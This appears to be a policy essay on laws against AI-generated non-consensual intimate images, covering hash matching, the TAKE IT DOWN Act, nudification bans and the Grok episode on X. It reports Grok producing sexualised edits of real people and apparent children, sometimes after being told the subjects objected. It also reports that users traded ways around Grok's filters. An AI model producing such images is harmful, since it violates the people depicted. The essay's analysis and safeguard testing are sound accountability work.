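Hash matching, which Dropbox used for copyrighted files, is also the usual way to find duplicate pictures. Any change to a file defeats an exact match, so image services often use a "perceptual" hash, which describes roughly what the picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. The eight comparisons in each row produce a hash of 64 ones and zeros. Saving the picture at lower quality changes only a few of them. The software declares two pictures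 a match if their hashes differ in few enough positions.

The cutoff for a match, meaning the number of positions in which two hashes may differ, is a matter of choice. If the hashes of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, they would differ in 32 of the 64 positions on average, and the binomial distribution would give the chance of a false match with any one registered image at a given cutoff.

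| Differences allowed | Chance that an unrelated picture matches | False matches per million uploads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 20 | 1 in 540 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 55% | 550,000 |

(Real pictures have more in common than coin tosses do, and working systems often use longer hashes, so the exact numbers would differ.)

Suppose someone generates another nude image of the same woman, with a new pose and background. By the software's measure, it would differ from the registered picture roughly as much as a photograph of a stranger would. To catch half of such images, the platform would have to allow about 32 differences, and it would then flag about half of all uploads. People can also edit a copy of the registered picture until it no longer matches.

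A platform could look for her face instead, but it would have to scan the faces in everyone's pictures, and a matching face would not show whether she consented. Writing in Techdirt (2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies AI-generated sexual imagery, accepts that a request from the person depicted may be the only way for a platform to know that an image is not lawful consensual pornography. But she warns that victims may struggle to keep up, because generative AI can quickly produce many distinct images and each one needs a request.

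The Act requires less than is technically possible to stop copies from spreading. The removal duty covers only copies on the platform that received the request, and the FTC's business guide treats further steps as voluntary. The guide suggests that platforms use hashes to stop removed images from reappearing, and that they share the hashes with StopNCII, a service for adults, or with a service for minors that is also called Take It Down. Other platforms can then block the same images without receiving copies of them.

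Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, proposed in 2025 that certain services should compare uploads with databases of known intimate images, and its rules on hash matching followed in 2026. This spares victims some work, because a service can block a registered image before anyone there has seen or reported it. But an image has to exist before anyone can register it, so the British approach has the same gap as the American one when someone generates a new image.

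### A removal form at a service that makes the images

On 20 May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC (2026) said the companies appeared to be breaking the Act because they gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms. In its template for the letters, the FTC tells each company that staff have "reason to believe" it is a covered platform, asks it to make contact within 48 hours to discuss compliance, and says the agency has made no formal finding of a violation.

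The letter does not explain which part of the definition applies. A nudify tool is hardly a forum for its users, so the better argument is probably that it makes NCII available in the regular course of its business. Even if the tool is covered, the removal duty applies to images "published on" the platform. If the website has a public gallery, or keeps each result at a web address customers can share, there is an image to remove, but if it sends the image to the customer and deletes its own copy, there may be nothing left to remove.

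The person in the photograph would also struggle to use the form. She has to identify the image and help the company find it, but she usually won't know which tool someone used, or even that someone used one. If she finds out and the company deletes the picture, the customer can still make another. A nudify company could meet its removal duties by answering every request within 48 hours and still carry on its main business.

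A more useful form would let her ask the company to stop generating images of her. The company could use hash matching to block the photograph the customer uploaded, but a different photograph of her would get past it. Blocking her face would be more effective, but she would have to give a nudify company a reference picture of herself. The Act does not require either measure.

The letters still warn the companies that they face penalties, and the threat of $53,088 per violation may persuade some to close or leave the American market. The FTC also reminded them that other laws apply, citing a 2018 case in which it treated the disclosure of intimate images without consent as a violation of its general consumer protection law. But the removal duty is an indirect way to stop the tools from undressing people, and some lawmakers have chosen to ban the tools themselves.

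### Compliance since May 2026

Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found a way to report synthetic intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store, but some were hard to find. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and appeared to require an account, although the FTC's guide encourages platforms to make reporting easy for people without an account. Snap's app had no option specifically for deepfakes. Indicator also cites a review by Cornell student Rachel Keels, which found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

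Indicator examined the forms but did not test what happens after someone submits one. X also had a nudity form in 2024, and the audit's reports through it led to no removals. Repeating that audit with the new form would be the obvious test, although the researchers would again have to make false statements.

*What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026), published three days after the deadline, reported that all the major platforms had set up ways to comply, but that advocates expected to need court cases before companies implemented the law properly. A more upbeat report from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that lobbied for the Act, is *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), which describes the first seizures of internet domains under the Act. These were presumably made under its criminal provisions, since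 the removal provisions give the FTC no power to seize a domain.

In September, the FTC was still asking people to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline, in a consumer alert titled *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency does not appear to have announced a case against a platform under the removal rule yet. There also seems to be no well-documented wrongful removal, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, because the Act does not require platforms to tell users why they removed an image, hear users' objections or publish figures.

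### The free-speech objection

Jess Miers, a law professor, accepts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) that NCII is a serious and gendered harm, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Pfefferkorn criticizes the incentives it creates. Platforms have very little time, face large penalties for leaving an image up and are protected if they wrongly remove one, while the Act does not penalize people who send false requests. She expects platforms to remove reported images without checking the requests, even afterwards.

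Pfefferkorn is most worried about sex workers, transgender people and political speech. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". She also fears that the FTC will enforce the law less strictly against platforms close to the administration, particularly X. She doubts that the duty to search for duplicates is constitutional. Federal law on child sexual abuse material requires platforms to report what they find but deliberately does not require them to look for it.

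Supporters can point out that platforms already had rules against this material, yet in the audit X did nothing about 25 reports made under its own policy. Posts also get most of their attention in the first day or two, so a slow and careful procedure might reach the right answer after most of the harm was done. Meta supported the law and told Indicator that it had complied for months before the deadline. Even Pfefferkorn thinks the removal duty could do a lot of good. She knows from her research that victims fear the pictures will come up whenever someone searches for their name.

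Judging by the Act's text, the political fear seems somewhat overstated, because an unflattering article or an ordinary photograph is not an intimate image and a platform can reject a request to remove it. Pfefferkorn notes that a fake picture of someone in a bikini also falls outside the definition. The risk to sex workers is more serious. A moderator can tell from a picture whether it shows nudity, which is easier than judging fair use in a copyright case, but not whether the person agreed to its publication. The Act requires a signature but not proof of identity. A former partner or a competitor could sign a performer's name and have her work removed, and she would have no right to an appeal.

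If a user objects to a removal, keeping the image down while a person reviews the objection would be safer than copying the counter-notice from copyright law. The platform would restore the image if the user showed that the person depicted agreed to its publication. A wrongly removed image would be missing for a few days, but a real victim's image would not reappear during the review. The Act does not prevent platforms from offering this review. A counter-notice would be a poor solution because it would put a disputed image back online unless the victim went to court, and it would reveal each party's name and address to the other, when either may have abused the other.

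Pfefferkorn wants platforms to disclose whether they hear appeals and how many images they have restored. She also wants them to publish how many requests they receive and reject, how quickly they act, and which companies send requests on other people's behalf. Most large platforms already publish similar figures for copyright requests. She thought it reasonable to expect the first numbers by the end of 2026.

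## Grok on X: image generation inside a social network

The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act was still almost five months away when a large platform began producing such images itself. Grok has a public account on X. Users tag it in a reply, and it answers where everyone can see. In late December 2025, X let it edit pictures, so anyone could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph, ask for a version with fewer clothes, and have the result appear beneath the original. Grok's developer, xAI, owned X at the time, so one company ran both the model that made the images and the network that spread them. (SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, now owns both, and xAI has become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Several of the lawsuits still use the old name.)

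### From launch to the first restrictions

The editing feature launched on 29 December, according to The Independent. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women and children, or put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

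On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that the company had seen its highest engagement ever on four days that month, though he did not mention the images. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk's first response to the pictures of digitally undressed people was to laugh at them.

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited Grok's image creation to users who pay for premium features. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and other governments opened or widened investigations, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). On 14 January, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also began blocking such requests in countries where the images are illegal. The same day, Musk wrote that Grok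 was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" when adult content was switched on, and that this would vary with local law.

The January block covered Grok's account on X. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

The company most recently described its safeguards in a statement on 23 November 2026, reported in Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. It said that classifiers, programs that sort material into permitted and forbidden, screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards. Oregon and Virginia sued the same day, alleging that Grok can still produce sexualised images of people without their consent.

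### Two estimates of the scale

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 29 December–8 January | 31 December–8 January |
| Images Grok posted | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1–7 January |
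| People counted | Women, men and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The Times used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to decide whether those pictures were sexual, and journalists then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to help with its analysis. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised. CCDH then scaled that share up to the total.

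With a random sample this large, the 3 million estimate has a sampling error of about 30,000 either way at 95% confidence. CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 images that appeared to show children is less precise because it is based on 101 pictures. The same calculation gives a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900.

The two totals are also closer than they look. CCDH's count for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent, and it covered two more days than the Times count. The Times count is useful support for CCDH's because CCDH is a campaigning organisation with a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

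The meaning of these numbers depends on the definition of "sexualised". CCDH included anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. This definition would include the picture Musk posted of himself in a bikini. Neither team established whether the people in the images had consented, or whether any particular image was illegal. Consent does not matter for children, but legality still depends on what the picture shows and on the person's age, which reviewers can only judge by eye. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the count does not establish.

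Even so, the episode was large. If only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

### What a 48-hour rule could have done

CCDH's estimate works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. Suppose X had removed every one of them exactly 48 hours after it appeared. Once the first two days had passed, the number online at any time would have been:

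L = λW = 190 per minute × 2,880 minutes ≈ 547,000 images

Grok posted images that appeared to show children at a rate of one every 41 seconds, so about 4,200 of those would also have been online. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok posted that many sexualised images in under four hours, though they were stills rather than videos.

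The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have led to the removal of fewer images than this calculation assumes, even if its removal duty had already applied, because it does not cover bikini pictures and works only on request. If every image had needed a request, the people depicted would have had to sign about 274,000 requests a day. At one minute per request, reviewing them would have taken 570 people working eight hours a day. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

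X left at least some of the worst material up for longer than 48 hours. South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, after at least a week online. The percentage comes from only about 29 pictures, so the true share could be between 20% and 38%, and CCDH's figure does not show how many of them anyone had reported to X.

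Oregon and Virginia allege that many of these images remained reachable at separate web addresses after X took them down, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). A post and its image can have different addresses, so deleting the post does not necessarily delete the image.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that users had Grok sexualise a photograph of her and remove her hijab. She also alleges that after she reported the images around 2 January, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) stresses that the allegations are unproven. If they are true, she could not have checked whether the images were gone without logging out or asking someone else to look.

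### What each remedy changed

In January, the attorneys general of more than thirty US states and territories asked xAI how it would end Grok's ability to make non-consensual intimate images and CSAM, eliminate existing images, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content (U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice, *Attorney General Gordon C. Rhea Demands Action from xAI*). The measures X and xAI have announced overlap with these demands, but each leaves part of the problem in place.

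| Measure | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting posts | Outputs | The original photograph, the request and the model |
| Suspending users, suing them or reporting them to the police | Users | Everyone else's use of the same tool |
| Paying users only | Access | Paying users' ability to make the same images |
| Blocking requests by country | Access | Images that people make elsewhere |
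| Refusing to undress real people | The capability, on Grok's X account | Grok's app and website |
| Classifiers on prompts and images | The capability, wherever they run | Anything the classifiers miss |

Conger and colleagues found that the limit to paying users significantly reduced the number of images Grok posted. Virginia's complaint is that the limit did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". It was also the least targeted of the measures, since it took image editing away from every non-paying user, including those who only wanted to make harmless edits such as brightening a holiday picture.

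The block of 14 January was narrower. When the Times journalists checked again, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule about revealing clothing has to draw a line, and users can ask for whatever is just on the permitted side.

Nine Reuters reporters then ran the most informative independent test. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026) describes how they prompted the chatbot to see when it would sexualise people without consent. Grok's public account had changed its behaviour, but the chatbot still complied some of the time, even when the reporters warned it that the people pictured did not consent. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, it edited some photographs after the reporters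 had told it that the subjects were abuse victims.

This result is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation in November that people obtained such images by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", because a user who volunteers that the subject objects is not trying to circumvent a safeguard. The company says it keeps adjusting its protections, so a test from February is weak evidence about Grok in December.

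More recent evidence is thin. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued. A safeguard that works most of the time would be expected to produce inconsistent results, and they make a fix difficult to verify. Suppose a filter lets through one forbidden request in twenty, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. Ruling out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence would take 59 refusals in a row, and the result would apply only to the kinds of request the tester had thought of.

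The January changes also made the problem harder to observe. CCDH and the Times could count images because Grok had posted them publicly. Such counts miss images made in the app unless the user publishes them. A fall in public posts therefore shows that fewer people saw these images on X, which is a benefit. But some users may have moved to the app, and only the company can see how many.

Measures against users are the least tested. xAI's count of more than 52,000 suspended accounts does not show how many of those users came back under another name. The company also reports suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, the US reporting system run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats the increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but better detection would also raise the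 number, and the total presumably includes uploads to X unrelated to Grok.

The quality of the reports is a more serious concern. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI has sent more than 135,000 reports since 2025, but investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 because the others lacked necessary information. The copyright record also shows that a large number of notices does not guarantee that they are usable.

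Unlike all of these measures, the user control that the attorneys general demanded would let the person in a photograph act before anyone made an image. An opt-out for each account would have stopped strangers from tagging Grok under a woman's own posts. It would do little about a photograph that a friend had posted, or one that somebody saved and uploaded to the app.

Nobody appears to have measured how many lawful requests the January block refuses. It probably refuses some, such as those from people editing pictures of themselves or from swimwear shops. But these users have other tools, and a rule that depends on whether the user supplied a real person's photograph blocks much less lawful expression than a ban on nudity would. Musk's distinction between real and imaginary adults is sensible, but the tests suggest that the company applied it unevenly.

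### British law covers the network better than the model

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. X is in the first group. It must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content there and take proportionate steps to prevent this for the most serious kinds, including CSAM and intimate image abuse. It must also remove illegal content swiftly when it learns of it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

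The Act applies differently to Grok's own app. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search the web, and it cannot make pornography. If it can make pornography, its provider must use age checks to keep children out, but the Act's rules on illegal content still generally do not cover what the chatbot creates in a private exchange. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok, but it was still considering a case against xAI over age checks.

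Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime in Britain, including when AI had made it, and from 6 February it was also a crime to create or request one. A user who typed such a request into Grok's app could therefore be committing an offence, but the Online Safety Act did not require the company operating Grok to refuse. Ofcom said that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. At that point the government had promised only to look at how chatbots should be regulated.

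Ofcom has since narrowed its investigation into X. In October 2026 it updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), to say that it would concentrate on illegal content. It had found that users who had not proved they were adults could reach some pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. This fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the investigation. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from legal but harmful material, without making findings on them.

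The remaining case was still open, and another update was due before the end of the year. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Separately, in September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

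On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator, began investigating X and xAI over how they developed Grok as well as how they deployed it. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful edits of people's pictures. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anybody shares the edited version, so privacy law could apply to the private app where the Online Safety Act does not.

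### The European duty to assess risk first

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create before any harm occurs. They must also make a separate assessment before launching a new function that could critically change those risks. On 26 January, the European Commission opened a case on whether X had done this for Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

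This is the closest any of these laws comes to regulating the capability itself. The Commission can ask whether X considered, before 29 December, what would happen if strangers could edit each other's photographs, and nobody has to find, identify or complain about an image first. It can also impose interim measures or accept binding commitments from X (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

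This approach is weak because the platform writes its own assessment. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. One of the reports also classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The editing feature may be missing only because X launched it at the very end of 2025, too late for the annual report. A separate assessment before launch is supposed to help in such cases.

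The Commission's case was still pending on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle sees it as a test of whether the EU will enforce its existing rules, because few people dispute that sexual images of children are illegal, whereas the Act's other targets, such as disinformation and addictive design, are much more contested. A slow investigation may still produce a good decision, but X made its main changes within about two weeks of the surge, amid public pressure and the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, before the Commission had opened its case.

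### Suing the user, suing the company

The lawsuits over Grok differ on who is responsible. xAI holds the user responsible. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Its November statement likewise calls for the prosecution of individuals who make such material.

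Oregon and Virginia both sued under consumer protection law, blaming the company's design choices. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked standard protections, including adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and images, outside evaluation, and monitoring of the tricks users found. Virginia points to xAI's published instructions to the model, in which the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. It also alleges that users openly traded ways around the limits that did exist, and that the company was slow to respond. Both complaints rely heavily on news reporting, so they partly repeat the evidence above. Baltimore had filed a similar case in March under its own consumer protection ordinance (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

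People depicted in the images have sued too. A minor in one proposed class action says that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also sued Stability AI, which released an earlier image model. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, in which a survivor of abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on abuse images, including Grok's own outputs. If this is true, deleting an image from X would not undo its effect on the model.

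The courts have so far settled mostly preliminary questions. In July, a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable (Law360, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Anonymity would be useful in any reporting system, since many people avoided filing copyright counter-notices because they would have had to reveal their identity. In September, a judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI has also failed to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026).

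The sequence of events in January favours the states on one point, which is that the company could have reduced the harm before launch. The number of images fell after X restricted who could make them, and Grok's account largely stopped producing bikini edits after X instructed it to stop, although the users had not changed in those two weeks.

The consumer protection claims fit that argument poorly. Virginia's case depends on the company having misrepresented its safeguards and concealed the risks, so a company that admitted its safeguards were poor might avoid liability. Oregon partly avoids this problem by also claiming that it was unconscionable to offer Grok without adequate safeguards, whatever the company said about them. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, compared with $2,500 in Virginia.

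Both states also want court orders, and the wording of those orders may matter more than the money. Rewriting a web page could satisfy an order to stop making misleading claims, but an order to stop Grok from undressing real people would require changing the product. The court would then need some way to test the change, including in the app, where outsiders cannot see what other users make.

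## Laws that ban nudification tools

Oregon and Virginia are asking judges to order changes to Grok. Some legislatures have gone further and banned the supply of nudification tools. These bans apply before anyone has made an image, so a woman does not have to find a fake image of herself and report it.

Deciding which tools to ban is hard because apps that few people would defend rely on much the same techniques as programs that restore old photographs or change the colour of a dress. One such app advertises with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", which RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, quoted to Minnesota's legislators. Minnesota's ban depends on what a service does, those in Texas and in England and Wales on what the maker intended, and Tennessee's on what the maker designed the tool for. The European Union's ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, is based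 on both a tool's purpose and its safeguards.

### Minnesota: what the service does

In February 2026, Jessica Guistolise told a committee of the Minnesota House that a close friend had taken a family picture from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images and videos of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. She still does not know where the images are, so a removal form would not help her much. Her testimony appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which defends the law that followed.

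That law is HF 1606. Under its text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users "nudify" a picture or video, or do it for them. An edit counts as nudification if it meets two conditions:

1. The result shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show.
2. The result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

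Neither condition depends on the owner's purpose or on whether the person in the picture agreed. The state's criminal code defines intimate parts to include the buttocks, breast, groin and inner thigh, so bikini pictures can qualify even though they fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

The law exempts services that require the user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment to control the result. The law does not apply to someone who paints a nude by hand in an image editor, or to the company that sold the editor.

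The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue, whereas she depends on the FTC to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule. She can seek punitive damages, a court order and up to three times her actual losses. The court order may be the most useful of these remedies, because a judge could require the company to change the tool as well as delete the picture.

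### England and Wales, Texas and Tennessee: what the tool is for

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares Minnesota's approach with laws that depend on purpose. The researchers work at MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator", meaning a program or service made with the intention of creating CSAM. The Act also criminalises generators of intimate images of adults who have not consented. A tool does not qualify merely because it can make such images.

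Texas law is narrower. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 bans building or supplying an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or intimate images of adults. Read literally, the word "sole" would let a developer avoid the ban by adding any other real purpose. Tennessee's HB 0769 applies to people who knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools designed to create CSAM. It does not cover tools for making intimate images of adults.

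Tests of purpose make sense in criminal law, where a conviction can mean prison and usually requires a guilty mind. They also leave ordinary software legal. But purpose is easy to hide. The word "undress" in an app's name is evidence of its purpose, but many tools that people use to make nude images have no such label. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under the English or American laws on generators that could show how much proof a court would want. They expect prosecutors to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as where a model circulated, how its maker advertised it, and what prompts and file names were on a seized computer.

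### The European Union: purpose or missing safeguards

The Council, which represents national governments, introduced the European ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's original proposal for amending the AI Act did not include the ban. Lawmakers had been pushing for one since the Grok episode.

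The ban covers CSAM and realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an AI system can fall under it if the system was designed to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" output in the absence of "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". The second condition can cover general-purpose models whose developers did not intend them for this use.

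The EU ban on nudification apps has an exception for systems with safeguards. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, on the political agreement reached in May, reports that negotiators included this exception to spare general-purpose models with effective protections. A developer who builds a system for nudification could not rely on the exception.

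It is less clear how good the safeguards must be. One law firm's summary uses the word "effective", while another firm, Paul Weiss, describes the requirement as "reasonable and adequate safety measures". "Effective" suggests that the safeguards must work, while "adequate" might excuse a careful developer whose filter still fails. Neither summary mentions a particular technique or a permitted failure rate, and regulators will have to apply the wording of the regulation rather than the summaries.

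The word "reproducible" raises a similar problem. If a filter lets through 1% of forbidden requests, a user who tries once will almost certainly fail, but one who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one image:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Whether that output is reproducible depends on how persistent the regulator assumes users are. Real attempts are not independent, because a prompt that works once will often work again, and users can share it. A regulator could reasonably treat the output as reproducible if such a prompt exists, even if the filter's average failure rate is tiny.

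The May agreement also covered businesses and other "deployers" that use AI systems to create this material, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who uses AI to make a nude image of a classmate would fall under national criminal law.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed these prohibitions and added them through the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans. The speed may explain some of the uncertainty about safeguards, but it doesn't make the basic design bad.

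### One image editor under five laws

The table shows how each law would probably treat a hypothetical image editor, first with no safeguards and then with a strong but imperfect filter. The editor is popular. It removes backgrounds, repairs old photographs and changes clothing, and its maker advertises it to families and small shops. Without safeguards, it also produces a realistic nude in seconds if a user uploads a picture of a clothed woman and asks for one.

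| Law | Test | Without safeguards | With a strong filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minnesota | Function | Unlawful | Unlawful when the filter fails, unless the skill exemption applies |
| England and Wales | Intent | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| Texas | Sole intent | Lawful | Lawful |
| Tennessee | Design, for CSAM only | Probably lawful | Lawful |
| European Union | Purpose, or foreseeable output without safeguards | Unlawful | Probably lawful |

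The table covers only the laws on tools. A user who made or shared the image could still have committed a separate offence, and other laws could apply to the company.

Now suppose fifty women report the editor to its maker, who does nothing. In Europe, the maker could no longer argue that the output was unforeseeable. In England or Tennessee, the reports might help a prosecutor argue that the maker had come to accept this use, but they would not show what the maker built the editor to do. They would make almost no difference in Texas, because the editor would still have other purposes. Minnesota's test does not depend on the maker's knowledge, so the first woman's image could be enough.

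### What xAI objects to, and how Minnesota answers

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July 2026, five days before HF 1606 took effect. The company accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent. Its claim is that the law restricts far more speech than this requires, in violation of the First Amendment.

The main comparison is with *State v. Casillas*, a 2020 case in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images. Masnick and Moody point out in *Nudification stories*, a series of Techdirt posts, that the court relied on the law's limits. The law applied only to intentional sharing without consent, concerned private images, and exempted protected speech such as journalism. xAI argues that HF 1606 has none of these limits. It has no consent element, no exemption for art, medicine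 or news, and no protection for companies that police misuse.

Minnesota first argues that HF 1606 regulates a tool, not speech. American courts apply their strictest test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a more lenient one to laws that do not. The state wants the more lenient test, and cites decisions about code for printing guns and software for breaking copy protection, in which courts treated the code as functional. It also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because the company says it already forbids them to nudify real people.

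The argument about tools is plausible for an app that only nudifies images. It is less plausible for an image editor, because HF 1606 allows the editor to change a dress from red to blue but not to remove it. Whether an edit is lawful depends on what the finished picture shows, which looks much like a rule about content. Minnesota replies that nudity is not inherently expressive, and that a law can require someone to look at a picture without targeting its message.

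**Consent.** Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator quoted by Masnick and Moody, says that if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by doing it. The state answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and that HF 1606 only stops her from using this technology. That answer works for a holiday picture, but a patient who wants to preview a breast reconstruction cannot photograph a result that doesn't exist yet.

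A practical reason for leaving consent out of these laws is that a service cannot tell whether the person pictured has agreed. Anyone could tick a box saying "she agreed", and Grok sometimes generated undressed images of people even after reporters told it that those people objected. But legislators could have allowed edits where the service had confirmed that the user was the person in the picture. This would require an identity check, which many users would dislike, but they could decline it and go without the feature.

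**Parody, art and news.** xAI gives the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says that HF 1606 fully exempts parody, because it applies only if a reasonable person would believe the picture. The office adds that a satirist could make the same image by hand in a program such as Photoshop.

The exemption seems narrower than that. The test is whether a reasonable viewer would believe that the intimate part belongs to the politician, not whether they would believe the event happened. People could recognise a picture of a senator wrestling a bear as a joke and still believe the bare chest is his. The suggestion about Photoshop is fair to professional artists, but it leaves people who can't draw with the least freedom.

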